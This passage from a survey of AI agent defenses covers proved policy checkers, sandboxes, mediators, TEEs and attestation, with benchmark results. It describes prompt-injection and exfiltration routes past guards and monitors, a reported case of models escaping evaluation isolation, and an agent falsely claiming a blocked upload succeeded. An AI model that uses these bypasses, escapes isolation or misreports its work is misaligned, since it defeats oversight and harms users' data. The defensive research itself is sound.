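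They tested the checker on the retail, airline and telecom tasks of τ²-bench with five small Qwen models, in 278 runs per model and condition. Agents without the checker made at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, and agents with it made none. Task success fell from 72.7% without the checker to 68.9% when it only refused calls, and to 70.9% when it also explained why. The drop to 70.9% could be due to chance.

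The largest of the five Qwen models also judged all the runs, including its own, against the full written policy. It flagged 9.7% of the runs without the checker and 6.5% of those with the checker and explanations. Some of the remaining flags were the judge's mistakes, but others concerned requirements that the Lean policy did not contain.

On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct prompt injection from 57.9% to 5.9%. The success rate on normal tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the test policy allowed almost no changes to data. The telecom tasks rarely require such changes, so they show the tradeoff more fairly. On them, the success rate of direct prompt injection fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, and normal task success stayed at about 75%.

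LeanGuard can also search for a corrected version of a blocked call and prove that the policy allows it. For example, if an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, the search can reduce the amount to 40, provided the task accepts a smaller sum. Sankar and colleagues ran the search on recorded refusals after the tests had finished. Of 1,613 refusals, 252 were due to the value of an argument, and the search found a proved correction for 88 of them, in a median of 2 milliseconds. Most of these corrections redirected a refund to the original payment method.

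The agents never received these corrections, so their effect on task success is unknown. The proof shows that the new call is permitted, and it relies on a separate, hand-written definition of which edits preserve the user's intent.

*Agenra* applies proofs to changes in a policy. Its permissions can run out, so widening one can block a legitimate task. Suppose an agent may delete file B once under a first permission and file A once under a second, and someone then widens the first to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, the checker uses up the first permission, and the agent can no longer delete B. The wider policy also lets the agent delete A twice.

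Agenra tries to prove that a revised policy still allows every sequence of calls that the old one allowed. In a test of 51 revisions, it certified all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that did not. The developers wrote these revisions themselves, so the result does not show how often real changes would pass. A certified revision is also not necessarily safe, since it can allow new sequences. For example, raising the email limit from one to two preserved every old sequence but also allowed a second email.

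Tests with live agents show how much the checker's protection depends on its policy. Planted instructions made an unguarded Qwen model send the whole private report in 15 of 20 runs. Agenra's checker reduced this to zero, as did a simple guard that the developers wrote by hand without proofs. Agenra's policy did not yet include the rule about which function must produce the email's body. When the developers replayed recorded calls, the proved checker allowed five emails with a body from the wrong source, while the simple guard allowed none. Adding the rule made the checker reject all five.

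### Where the errors enter

NOMOS, by contrast, uses neither a solver nor a prover. Yu and colleagues found defects in 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline domain and 7 of 53 for retail, which suggests that many errors appear when a language model turns the written policy into rules. They found these defects through simple comparisons of each rule with the list of tools and their arguments, and with two small tables about the conditions that rules can use.

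| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Rule applies to all tools and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Rule reads an argument that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the system can ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| Rule demands the customer's confirmation for a mere lookup | 5 | 0 |
| Rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |

To test what these checks prevent, a fresh set of candidates was generated with all the checks switched off. Of the resulting rules, 8 of the 14 for airlines and 3 of the 5 for retail could never work. A stronger model did not remove the problem, as 6 of its 91 airline candidates read an argument that the tool did not have.

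Like a solver, a proved checker would enforce these defective rules exactly as written. NOMOS examines rules one at a time, so it can pass two rules that block each other. It also cannot tell whether a working rule matches the policy's meaning. For example, the airline's policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket but allows a change of cabin. Both changes use the same tool, and the NOMOS rule blocked that tool for every basic economy booking. Yu and colleagues' hand-written reference rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it.

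Solvers and provers are most useful for questions about combinations, such as whether every path through a plan obeys the policy, and much less useful for working out what a single rule means.

### What the proofs leave trusted

Even a correct policy relies on software that the proofs do not cover. *Agenra* lists such parts of its own system, and the table shows how a fault in each could affect the email to Alice.

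| Trusted part | Its job | Possible effect of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Policy translation | A Python program converts the policy for the Lean core | The core enforces a limit of ten emails instead of one |
| Transport | Messages carry each call to the core and the decision back | The core checks Alice's address, but the real call contains another |
| Dispatch | Python runs the tool after approval | The program logs a refusal and sends the email anyway |
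| Compiler and runtime | They turn the Lean functions into a running program | The program behaves differently from the functions in the proofs |

The guarantee also depends on every relevant send, write and protected response passing through a point that the monitor covers, which is the mediation that Anderson required. Sankar and colleagues also assume this, and they assume that the component that gathers facts for the checker reports them accurately.

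*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states seven assumptions behind its machine-checked theorems. One is that a trusted interpreter runs the plan, so the model cannot skip or alter steps. Another is that a new session erases everything the model retained from untrusted content, which fails if the agent has memory that lasts between sessions. A third is that attackers cannot write to trusted sources, so a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders does not count as trusted.

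Most of these assumptions concern the agent and its inputs, while the machine underneath is usually trusted outright. *Kairos* allows for a fully hostile agent but assumes that the host and monitor are trusted and correct. *Agenra* requires that the monitor and dispatch path be protected from modification, but its own boundary is a feature of the Python process and does not isolate the monitor from arbitrary Python code.

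More proofs about the rules cannot remove this assumption. A Lean proof is about a function as written in its source code, and it establishes that whenever the function returns "allow", the call and its history satisfy the policy. Lean verifies this once, when the developer builds the program. The proof does not establish that a particular server is running that function at a given time, which is a physical fact about the server.

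An administrator of the host could edit the running program so that refused emails go out anyway. The theorem would still be true of the original function, but the server would no longer be running that function. The administrator could instead alter the program's stored records so that the whole report counts as public output of the function that selects the public fields. The core would then follow its rules and approve the email. A self-test would not help much, because an altered program can report the hash of the original, so evidence that the program is unaltered has to come from something the administrator does not control.

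## Software sandboxes and effects outside the checked call

Even a correct checker that nobody has altered can miss what an agent does, because a tool call only describes an action. Suppose the airline agent has a tool for running scripts and proposes to run `daily_report.py`. The checker receives the tool's name and the file's name, and both satisfy the policy. Once the script starts, it can open any file or network connection available to the agent's user account. The checker doesn't receive these actions because they aren't tool calls.

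Reading the command more closely does not solve this. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) gives an example with three shell commands. The first uploads a harmless status report to GitHub. The second copies a confidential inventory over the report. The third is identical to the first, but now it uploads the inventory. When a command runs a script, its text reveals even less. Running the command would show its effects, but by then the data may have left the machine.

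Engineers therefore also restrict the running program, whatever call started it.

### What each kind of sandbox confines

A program can calculate in its own memory without help, but it needs the operating system's kernel to open a file, connect to a network or start another program. These requests are called system calls, and many sandboxes work by restricting them. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that combines several such restrictions and needs no administrator rights. A micro-VM instead runs the program in a small virtual machine with its own minimal kernel, which keeps the program away from the host's kernel altogether.

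| Mechanism | What it confines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Path rules | The folders a program may read or change | Harmful changes inside a permitted folder |
| System-call filter | The kinds of request a program may make to the kernel | Harmful use of the permitted kinds |
| Network rules | The ports and hosts a program may contact | Secrets sent to a permitted host |
| Resource limits | Memory, processor time, open files and number of processes | Any harm that needs few resources |
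| Micro-VM | Access to the host's kernel and to files the host has not shared | Misuse of shared files and of any network route out |

Sandlock sets as many rules as possible before the program starts, and the kernel enforces them. Other decisions depend on values that exist only at run time, such as the address the program tries to contact. A supervisor process outside the sandbox makes these decisions. It copies the address, checks the copy and opens the connection itself, so the program cannot substitute a different address after the check.

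Some of Sandlock's limits are weaker than they look. Its memory limit counts only the memory a program requests through certain system calls. Wang and Zheng consider this enough for buggy code, but recommend Linux control groups against a program that deliberately tries to exhaust the kernel. Rules about individual web pages work on encrypted traffic only if the program accepts a certificate from the sandbox. Otherwise, the sandbox can only restrict which address and port the program contacts.

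All these restrictions rely on the kernel that the program shares with the host, and Wang and Zheng exclude attacks on that kernel from their threat model. In a micro-VM, a hostile program would have to break out through the hypervisor. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) divides the protection a micro-VM needs into two boundaries. One protects the host from the agent, and the other controls traffic between the VM and the outside network. Without the second, the agent can still send out any data the user has shared with the VM.

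Stronger isolation usually takes longer to start. Wang and Zheng put the startup time at about 6 milliseconds for Sandlock, 100 for the micro-VM software Firecracker and 300 for a Docker container. The difference matters for a coding agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox, though Prasakis recruited through personal and university networks and does not treat the figure as representative.

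*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that a sandbox works only if it mediates all the relevant effects. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI models under internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

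### Tether: checking effects before they become permanent

Fixed sandbox rules cannot separate the two uploads in the GitHub example, because both send the same file to the same host. Tether separates them by combining a sandbox with the data labels described in the previous section. It handles each command in four steps:

1. It runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system, so that any changes stay separate from the real files.
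2. It records the command's system calls, while a proxy holds every outgoing network request.
3. It translates the system calls into a short list of abstract actions, such as reading, copying and uploading.
4. It checks these actions against a policy written in Lean. If the policy permits them, Tether keeps the file changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise, it discards them.

Let σ(*f*) stand for the label of file *f*. When a command copies file *a* to file *b*, Tether updates the label of *b*:

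σ(b) = σ(a) ⊔ loc(b)

Here loc(*b*) is the label of the folder that contains *b*, and ⊔ combines labels as before. In the example, the report starts as public, so the first upload passes. The copy gives the report the inventory's "sensitive" label. The second upload is then blocked, because the rule allows only public files to go to outside hosts.

System calls show that a program read one file and wrote another, but not whether the written text came from the file it read. Tether assumes that it did, which avoids missing a leak but causes some false alarms.

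The policy used in the tests has 24 rules. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of it in Lean for action sequences of any length, including that data labeled secret never enters the agent's context. These proofs are about abstract actions, so they hold for a real command only if Tether correctly translates the command's system calls into those actions. The team tested this translation rather than proving it correct. They generated file operations with known correct outcomes, ran them through many different operating-system mechanisms, and compared Tether's decisions with the expected ones.

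#### The replay test and its scope

The main test used recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. MonitoringBenchHonest covers system administration, and LinuxArena covers software engineering on systems with several services. In some runs the agent did only its assigned task, and in others it also pursued a harmful side task. Sistla and colleagues rebuilt the environments and replayed the runs step by step. They used the same rules throughout and set the labels and permitted hosts from each main task's description, without using information about the side task.

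They replayed the same runs against Auto Mode, the language-model monitor in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, both with its default rules and with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

| Benchmark | Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 2.3% |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode, default | 173 of 199 | 35.3% |
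| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode with the policy | 164 of 199 | 14.7% |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 5.0% |
| LinuxArena | Auto Mode, default | 142 of 145 | 5.7% |
| LinuxArena | Auto Mode with the policy | 143 of 145 | 1.7% |

Auto Mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts, the gap Tether addresses. But on LinuxArena, Auto Mode with the policy missed only two attacks and raised far fewer false alarms than Tether.

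The perfect score covers only "in-scope" runs, in which every action ran in the foreground and Tether could record and model its effects. Sistla and colleagues excluded runs with background processes or database operations, runs that needed outside services they could not imitate, and runs they could not replay to the end. They also excluded purely semantic attacks, such as malicious code written into a file that the agent may edit. No rule about data flows catches such an attack, because the flow is permitted.

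These exclusions are large. A reported 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs would need a language model to judge the content. Tether can detect and block background processes and database connections, which would intercept another 36.3% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 71.5% of LinuxArena runs. But a blanket block would also stop an agent whose task is to query a database. The exclusions also favor Tether in the comparison, because they remove the attacks that a language-model monitor is better able to catch.

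The false-alarm rate may be higher on new tasks, because the team refined the policy by running it on benchmark traces. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, a monitor with Tether's overall false-alarm rate of 4.7% would raise about 47 false alarms for every attack it stopped. Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved edits to protected files that the task had not asked for, and 7 involved undeclared outside hosts. Sistla and colleagues consider these blocks justified and suggest that Tether could ask the user instead. The other 17 involved broad searches that happened to open secret files.

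A recorded agent cannot change its approach after a refusal, so the team also had a live agent try to get past the monitor on ten tasks. Attacks succeeded 40% of the time against the monitor's first version and never against the third, after the team fixed gaps in the tracing. A second model discarded any action outside Tether's scope, so this result has the same limits as the replay.

### A guard, a sandbox and the exit between them

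Many agents need to send data out, which a sandbox without a network connection prevents. One solution is a mediator, a program on the host that sends approved requests for the agent. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) studied what happens when an injected instruction makes a coding agent add a secret to a report for an approved service.

Singh and Srinivasa compared five configurations. The guard inspects each proposed call, but for web requests it checks only the destination. The sandbox has no network connection and makes protected files read-only. They counted harm if a secret reached either of two test servers, the agent contacted the unauthorized server, or a protected file changed. They measured this from the servers' records and the saved files, independently of the guard and sandbox logs.

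| Configuration | Harmful attack runs, first test | Normal tasks completed, first test | Harmful attack runs, larger test | Normal tasks completed, larger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
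| The same, with a check for secret lines | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox alone prevented all observed harm, but every normal task that needed an upload failed. The mediator restored the uploads but also delivered secrets, because the guard had approved the destination and nothing checked the contents. The last configuration blocks any request that contains a complete line from a file of secrets. In the larger test, the agent twice sent a secret value without the rest of its line, and the check missed it both times.

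The problem also appeared with existing products. Singh and Srinivasa ran 80 tests with SafeAgents, a guard with a scanner and a language-model judge, and NVIDIA's sandbox OpenShell. OpenShell alone allowed no harm in 12 attack runs but completed only two of four normal runs. With both products and a mediator, all four normal runs succeeded, but two of the seven valid attack runs each delivered the complete file of secrets through a request that the judge never examined.

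A stricter mediator can check the whole message. One version accepted only a few exact texts and stopped both attacks, but it also rejected both legitimate uploads because the agent had written the line break in a different notation. After each of the four refusals, the agent reported that it had published the message. A version that treated the notations as equivalent allowed both legitimate uploads and still stopped both attacks. This check works because the permitted content is one fixed public message. A free-form report would be much harder to check.

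The study shows that this failure can happen, but not how often it would happen in practice. It used one model, researcher-written attacks that did not adapt to the defenses, and two repeats of each task. The sandbox's two failures on normal tasks in the first test came from the same task. In that test, half of the attack runs caused no harm even without protection, so the absence of harm from those attacks is not evidence that a defense worked. Even if the 14 runs were independent, zero harmful runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to 19%.

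The sandboxed configurations also ran some checks before the call reached the sandbox, so the sandbox did not cause every refusal. The measurements could also miss harm. In a separate set of 72 runs, the detector missed three disclosures in which the agent had encoded the secret, two of them with the guard in place. In the tests with SafeAgents, the judge returned no usable answer in 12 runs, which remain unscored. A later replay suggested that its answers had hit a length limit.

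### Keeping the check out of the agent's reach

The mediator has to check content as well as destinations, and the agent must not be able to change or bypass that check. Engineers can largely achieve this without special hardware by putting the check in a separate program that controls what leaves the sandbox.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) puts a proxy between the agent's tools and the service they use. The proxy holds the service's credentials and gets the agent's identity from the platform, so the agent cannot claim a different one. The proxy can refuse a call, hold it for outside approval or let it through. It can also narrow a search before the service runs it, and remove records and fields from the reply before the model receives them. The data's owner sets the maximum permissions, and a second policy for each agent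 can only reduce them.

Millstone and colleagues tested the proxy with four models on 71 tasks in simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two business systems for tracking work. They planned 3,621 trials across all configurations. They counted a trial as a failure if protected data entered the model's context, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change went through. With six data-handling rules in the prompt, 57.6% of trials failed without the proxy and 0.2% failed with it. When they gave each family of related scenarios equal weight, the proxy reduced the failure rate by an estimated 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

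The prompt rules alone mainly changed the agent's final answers. They cut exact disclosures in those answers from 27.5% to 3.7% of trials, but protected data still entered the model's context in 52.1% of trials, compared with 55.1% without the rules.

The proxy also reduced the share of trials in which the agent did what the user asked, from 79.1% to 60.9%. Part of this drop was intended, since the policy refused or held the requested action in 12 of the 71 tasks. The share of trials in which the agent did useful work without a leak or violation rose from 22.0% to 58.9%. The tasks were chosen to trigger the policy, so the results are weak evidence of how often the proxy would obstruct ordinary work.

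Removing a value from a reply does not stop the agent from working it out. In four trials with the proxy, the answer contained a protected email address that the model had never received. The agent had inferred it from the person's name and the company's usual address format. In another trial, the agent learned about a hidden field by searching on it and comparing the number of results.

The proxy controls only calls that pass through it, so a script with its own network connection could bypass it. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) removes that route by running each job in a Firecracker micro-VM without a network card. Commands from the host, outgoing connections and finished work all pass through channels that the host controls. Before the host starts a command, opens a connection or copies a changed file back into the user's project, it requests a decision from a separate program, the signer.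 The signer, which the agent cannot reach, records each decision with a cryptographic signature. If the signer stops responding, no new command or connection can start.

The agent doesn't hold real passwords or keys. It receives a placeholder, and a proxy on the host replaces the placeholder with the real key only in requests to the service that the key belongs to.

Tracekit Box does not separately record the processes that a command starts inside the VM. It also restricts which hosts the agent may contact but does not check what the agent sends them, so a permitted service can still receive a secret from a shared file, as in Singh and Srinivasa's tests. All 13 of Ghosh's scripted end-to-end checks passed, including those for a refused connection, a blocked attempt to misuse a key and the verification of a signed record. Automated tests with malformed input found nine faults, which Ghosh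 fixed. The most serious could have sent a real key to the wrong site. Ghosh has not yet tested the system against a capable agent that is trying to escape, or measured how much it slows agents down.

All of these designs trust the machine they run on. Tether's trusted computing base includes the host's kernel. Millstone and colleagues trust the platform, the proxy and the service behind it, and exclude a compromised platform or proxy from their threat model. Ghosh trusts the host and its administrator, and the current version requires the signer to run on that host. The signatures reveal any change to a record after signing, but they do not show which machine produced the record. An administrator with full control of the host could use the signer's key to sign a false record that would pass the signature check.

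## How hardware isolates an agent and proves what is running

An administrator could forge Ghosh's records because the signer's key sits in memory that the host can read. Encrypting the disk and the network connection would not prevent this. The processor needs the key, the rule file and the booking time unencrypted while it uses them, and on an ordinary server the host can read and change them then. A TEE protects data while it is in use, and its signed report lets outsiders check which software started inside it.

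### How the processor keeps the host out

AMD's server processors offer a TEE for whole virtual machines, called SEV-SNP. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that a small separate processor on the chip creates a random encryption key for each virtual machine. It loads the key into the memory controller, the part of the chip that moves data to and from the memory modules. The controller encrypts everything the virtual machine writes to its private memory and decrypts it when the virtual machine reads it. Whenever the hypervisor takes over, the hardware also encrypts the virtual machine's registers, which hold the values the virtual machine was working on. The hypervisor never receives the key, so an administrator who copies the server's memory gets only encrypted data.

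Encryption alone does not stop the host from changing data, because the hypervisor still controls which physical memory each of the virtual machine's addresses maps to. For example, the email policy in *Agenra* allows one attempt to send, and the checker records that attempt in memory. The host could save an encrypted copy of that memory before the attempt and restore it afterward, without being able to read it. The checker would then treat the attempt as unused and allow a second email.

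AMD's earlier designs, SEV and SEV-ES, had no defense against this. SEV-SNP adds a table with an entry for every 4-kilobyte page of physical memory. Each entry records which virtual machine owns the page, the address where it should appear, and whether the virtual machine has accepted it. The processor checks the table whenever the virtual machine uses its private memory, and blocks the hypervisor from writing to that memory. If the hypervisor reassigns a page, the hardware clears the acceptance mark, which only the virtual machine can set again. The virtual machine's next access to the page then causes a fault, and a correctly written virtual machine shuts down. A program therefore either reads the value it last wrote or gets an error.

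The host controls everything else. It can pause the virtual machine or switch it off, and it carries the network and disk traffic, so the software inside has to encrypt whatever it sends or stores. For the airline, the encrypted connection to the reservation system must end inside the virtual machine, or the host could change the booking time before the checker receives it. The design also depends on the assumptions that AMD's chips, firmware and key management can be trusted, that the software inside the virtual machine can be trusted, and that the cloud company doesn't physically tamper with the running hardware. Researchers have broken some of these assumptions in practice.

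### What each platform encloses

TEEs differ in how much they protect. Forough and colleagues compare the main platforms for use with agents:

| Platform | What it encloses | Main limit for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Selected parts of a program, in a "process enclave" | Little protected memory, slow switches in and out, no protection on the graphics processor |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | Little separation between the programs inside |
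| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | Two protected machines cannot share protected memory, because each has its own key |
| Arm CCA | A whole virtual machine, called a realm | Mostly research prototypes so far |
| NVIDIA confidential GPU | Memory and computation on the graphics processor | Needs a TEE such as TDX or SEV-SNP on the main processor |

A process enclave keeps the trusted computing base small. The airline could put only the checker and its rule file in an SGX enclave and leave the agent loop outside. But the host would then control the loop and could skip the checker, unless the enclave also held the only credential that the reservation system accepts. A confidential virtual machine can hold the loop, the checker, the rules and the credentials, usually without changes to the software. But its trusted computing base includes a whole operating system, and a flaw in any privileged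 part of that system can expose the rest.

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which a TEE on the main processor does not cover. Once the server copies the model's weights and the conversation to an ordinary GPU, the host may be able to read them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how NVIDIA's B200 GPU and Intel TDX together protect this data. The system encrypts the data and commands sent between the main processor and the GPU, and the traffic between GPUs. A remote party checks one signed report for the virtual machine and another for the GPU, and the GPU releases its session keys only after these reports pass.

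The two researchers ran the same workloads on the same server with the protection on and off. Well-configured models lost about 1–3% of their throughput, while unadjusted standard software lost 30–40%. Training on eight GPUs lost 10–13%. The GPU calculated just as fast with the protection on, and the slowdown came from communication. Each command sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. In a synthetic test that sent 181 separate commands for each step of text generation, a step took 2.4 times as long with the protection on. Bundling the commands reduced the slowdown to 4%. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai. They measured only speed and assumed that the protection was secure.

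*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) similarly found a throughput loss of 4–8% on NVIDIA's older H100, and the loss shrank as inputs and batches grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the H200, so a lightly loaded agent can lose proportionally more throughput than a busy service. Protection also affected heavy use in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), where the larger of two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests.

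### AgenTEE: isolation without a policy check

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) uses Arm CCA to protect an agent that runs on the user's device. It assumes that the agent's developer, the model's supplier and the makers of connected applications do not trust one another or the device's operating system. It therefore puts the agent loop, the model and the applications in separate realms.

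Each realm starts from a public image that contains no secrets and sends its owner a signed attestation over an encrypted connection. The owner checks the attestation, then sends the weights, prompts or code it wants to keep private. The realms also check one another's attestations before exchanging messages through shared memory that the operating system cannot read. The hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time, but firmware controls what it can do to a realm. This removes the hypervisor, which has about 300,000 lines of code, from the trusted computing base. The firmware has about 27,000 lines.

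Abdollahi and colleagues tested a chatbot and a travel planner, each with two small language models. AgenTEE increased total query time by less than 5.15% compared with running the same components as ordinary processes. In the worst case, a chatbot query took 98.25 seconds instead of 93.45. The increase was less than 2.53% compared with ordinary virtual machines.

These figures are medians over nine queries on a prototype board, because nobody yet sold hardware with Arm CCA. The larger model had only one billion parameters. Forough and colleagues cite a 22% overhead from other work on running models under Arm CCA, so the AgenTEE result may not hold for other devices and workloads.

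AgenTEE has no policy checker. If a planted note misled the agent, the realms would protect the resulting tool call from the host just as they protect a correct one. Some systems, such as Omega, also run a policy check inside the protected hardware.

### Remote attestation, step by step

Isolation is of little use to a distant customer who cannot tell whether it is switched on. An airline that rents a server needs evidence that its checker, and not a modified copy, is running in a real TEE. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the procedure for a public program *f* that takes an input *x* and possibly a secret input *s*, and returns a response *r*:

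1. The platform loads *f* into the TEE and computes a hash of it, the measurement *m*.
2. The program computes its response, r = f(x, s).
3. The program also computes a commitment to the input and the response, d = Hash(x, r).
4. The platform signs *m* and *d* together with a key that the host cannot read. The result is the attestation document σ.
5. The user, or anyone else who receives *x*, *r* and σ, verifies them.

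A hash works like a fingerprint. Changing one character of the response gives a different value of *d*, and nobody can feasibly construct another response with the same value. Each part of the verification catches a different kind of change:

| Check | What it reveals if it fails |
|---|---|
| The signing key's certificates lead back to the platform's maker | The report may come from software that imitates a TEE |
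| The signature matches the document | Someone altered the document after signing |
| *m* equals the expected measurement | A different program ran |
| *d* equals the hash of *x* and *r* | The input or response is not the one the program committed to |

Asad and colleagues describe AMD's certificate chain. A root key that AMD keeps offline in special hardware signs a key for each family of processors. The family key signs a certificate for each chip, and the chip's own key signs the report. The chip derives this key from its firmware version and from secrets fused into it during manufacture, so changing the firmware changes the key. A verifier needs a trusted copy of AMD's root certificate, because an attacker on the network could otherwise supply a fake one. It should also check whether AMD has revoked the chip's certificate, reject firmware with known flaws, and make sure debugging was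 off.

AMD's processor computes the measurement page by page as it loads the virtual machine. In simplified form, it updates the running hash *D* for each page like this:

Dᵢ = SHA-384(Dᵢ₋₁, SHA-384(pageᵢ), addressᵢ, typeᵢ, permissionsᵢ)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Each hash value depends on the one before it, so loading the same pages in a different order or at different addresses changes the final value, *m*.

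The verifier needs the expected value in advance, so someone must build the same software and get exactly the same bytes. Even a date stamp from the compiler changes the measurement. The owner can also sign the expected value before launch and give it to the host. AMD's processor then starts the virtual machine only if its software matches that value.

The measurement may not cover a policy checker's rules. On a typical AMD system, it covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the first files loaded with it and the startup settings, but not files that the virtual machine reads from disk later. If the airline keeps its rule file on that disk, someone could change the limit from 24 hours to 240 without changing *m*. Developers can detect such a change by having the measured software check the disk against a known hash before using it.

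### Why a verifier needs a nonce

All four checks can succeed on an old attestation report. Suppose a virtual machine with the correct checker produces a report on Monday. On Tuesday, the host runs a modified checker and shows the airline Monday's report. The signature is valid and the measurement matches the expected value, but the program described in the report is no longer running.

To prevent this, the airline sends a nonce, a random number *n* that it uses only once. The program includes the nonce in the data that the platform signs, for example as:

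d = Hash(n, x, r)

Monday's document cannot contain a nonce that the airline chose on Tuesday. The modified checker can request a new document with the right nonce, but that new document will contain the modified checker's measurement.

A nonce does not show where the connection ends, so the host could forward the nonce to a genuine virtual machine and return that machine's report while the airline talks to the modified checker. Asad and colleagues describe how a program can rule this out by creating the key pair for its encrypted connection inside the TEE and putting a hash of the public key in the signed report. Because the private key never leaves the TEE, a connection that uses it must end there. AMD's report has 64 bytes for such data, so a program that needs to commit to more data must hash it first.

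The data inside a freshly attested program can also be old. Forough and colleagues point out that the host may return a protected virtual machine to an earlier snapshot or feed it messages it has already processed. If a checker restarted from a state saved before its one permitted email was sent, it would allow the email again. SEV-SNP's page table protects a running machine but cannot detect old data on a disk, so the system also needs a record that the host cannot roll back.

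### Proof-of-Guardrail: testing a developer's promise

Jin and colleagues use attestation to guard against a dishonest or careless developer. The developer offers an agent as an online service and advertises a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's inputs, tool calls and answers. The developer might leave out the guardrail or run a weaker version, and users could not tell because they see only the answers. Users also cannot inspect the whole agent, because the developer wants to keep its prompts and other details private.

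Proof-of-Guardrail puts an open-source guardrail inside a public wrapper program. The TEE measures the wrapper and the guardrail before it loads the private agent as the secret input *s*, so the measurement identifies the guardrail without revealing the agent. The wrapper sends all traffic between the agent and its language model through the guardrail, then requests an attestation that covers the response.

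The test system ran the open-source agent OpenClaw with GPT-5.1 in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE service. Jin and colleagues simulated tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100 and the response in another 100. Verification detected all 210 changes. The altered code produced a wrong measurement, the altered attestation had an invalid signature and the altered response had a wrong hash. The trials confirm that the implementation carries out its checks correctly, but they did not include attacks on the enclave itself.

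The team also measured how much longer each task took inside the TEE. They used two guardrails, the content-safety model Llama Guard 3 and the fact-checking program Loki.

| Task | Without TEE | With TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 safety check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Response in the safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Response in the fact-checking test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

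The paper reports an average overhead of 34%, although the plain mean of these four increases is 30%. Creating an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and verifying it took 5. Jin and colleagues consider the delay acceptable for a chatbot.

The server cost 18.5 times as much, at $0.192 an hour compared with $0.0104, a difference of about 18 cents an hour. Most of the extra cost comes from memory. The enclave has to hold the entire guardrail system, including its own Linux kernel, so it needs a much larger rented machine than OpenClaw does alone.

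Amazon's platform fits this threat model but would not fit one with a hostile cloud company, because Jin and colleagues trust Amazon's hypervisor to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys. Their proof can expose a developer who rents a server from Amazon and skips the guardrail.

### Why proof of execution is not proof of safety

In the safety test, Llama Guard 3 recognized 54% of the unsafe examples (a recall of 0.54), and only 59% of the examples it flagged were unsafe. A response that the guardrail wrongly approves can still carry a valid proof, because the guardrail did run and approved that response. The attestation establishes that a particular program processed the response, but running that program inside a TEE doesn't change its error rate.

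A dishonest developer can make the errors more frequent by looking for ways around the guardrail, which has to be public so that users can compute its measurement. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting genuine proofs. The private agent, which the TEE does not measure, might also bypass the guardrail if it could run commands inside the enclave. To prevent this, Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer supply only prompts, not executable code.

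Two details of the test system limit the proof further. The attestation covered the code that called the safety model, Llama Guard 3, but not the model itself, which ran outside the enclave behind another company's interface. Jin and colleagues note that the wrapper can check the outside service's certificate, which helps prove that it contacted the right company, but that users must decide whether to trust that company. In the version for Telegram, the signed data also left out the user's question, so a short answer such as "No" could pass verification even if someone presented it as the answer to a different question.

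The same limits apply to a policy checker. If the airline's translated policy contains only half of the 24-hour rule, attestation can confirm that this exact file was loaded unchanged, but the checker will still allow the cancellation of a 30-hour-old booking. Asad and colleagues explain that a measurement identifies a program but doesn't describe how it behaves. A program with a hidden backdoor has a measurement like any other, and a program that an attacker takes over after launch keeps its original measurement.

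### Signed credentials and hash-chained logs

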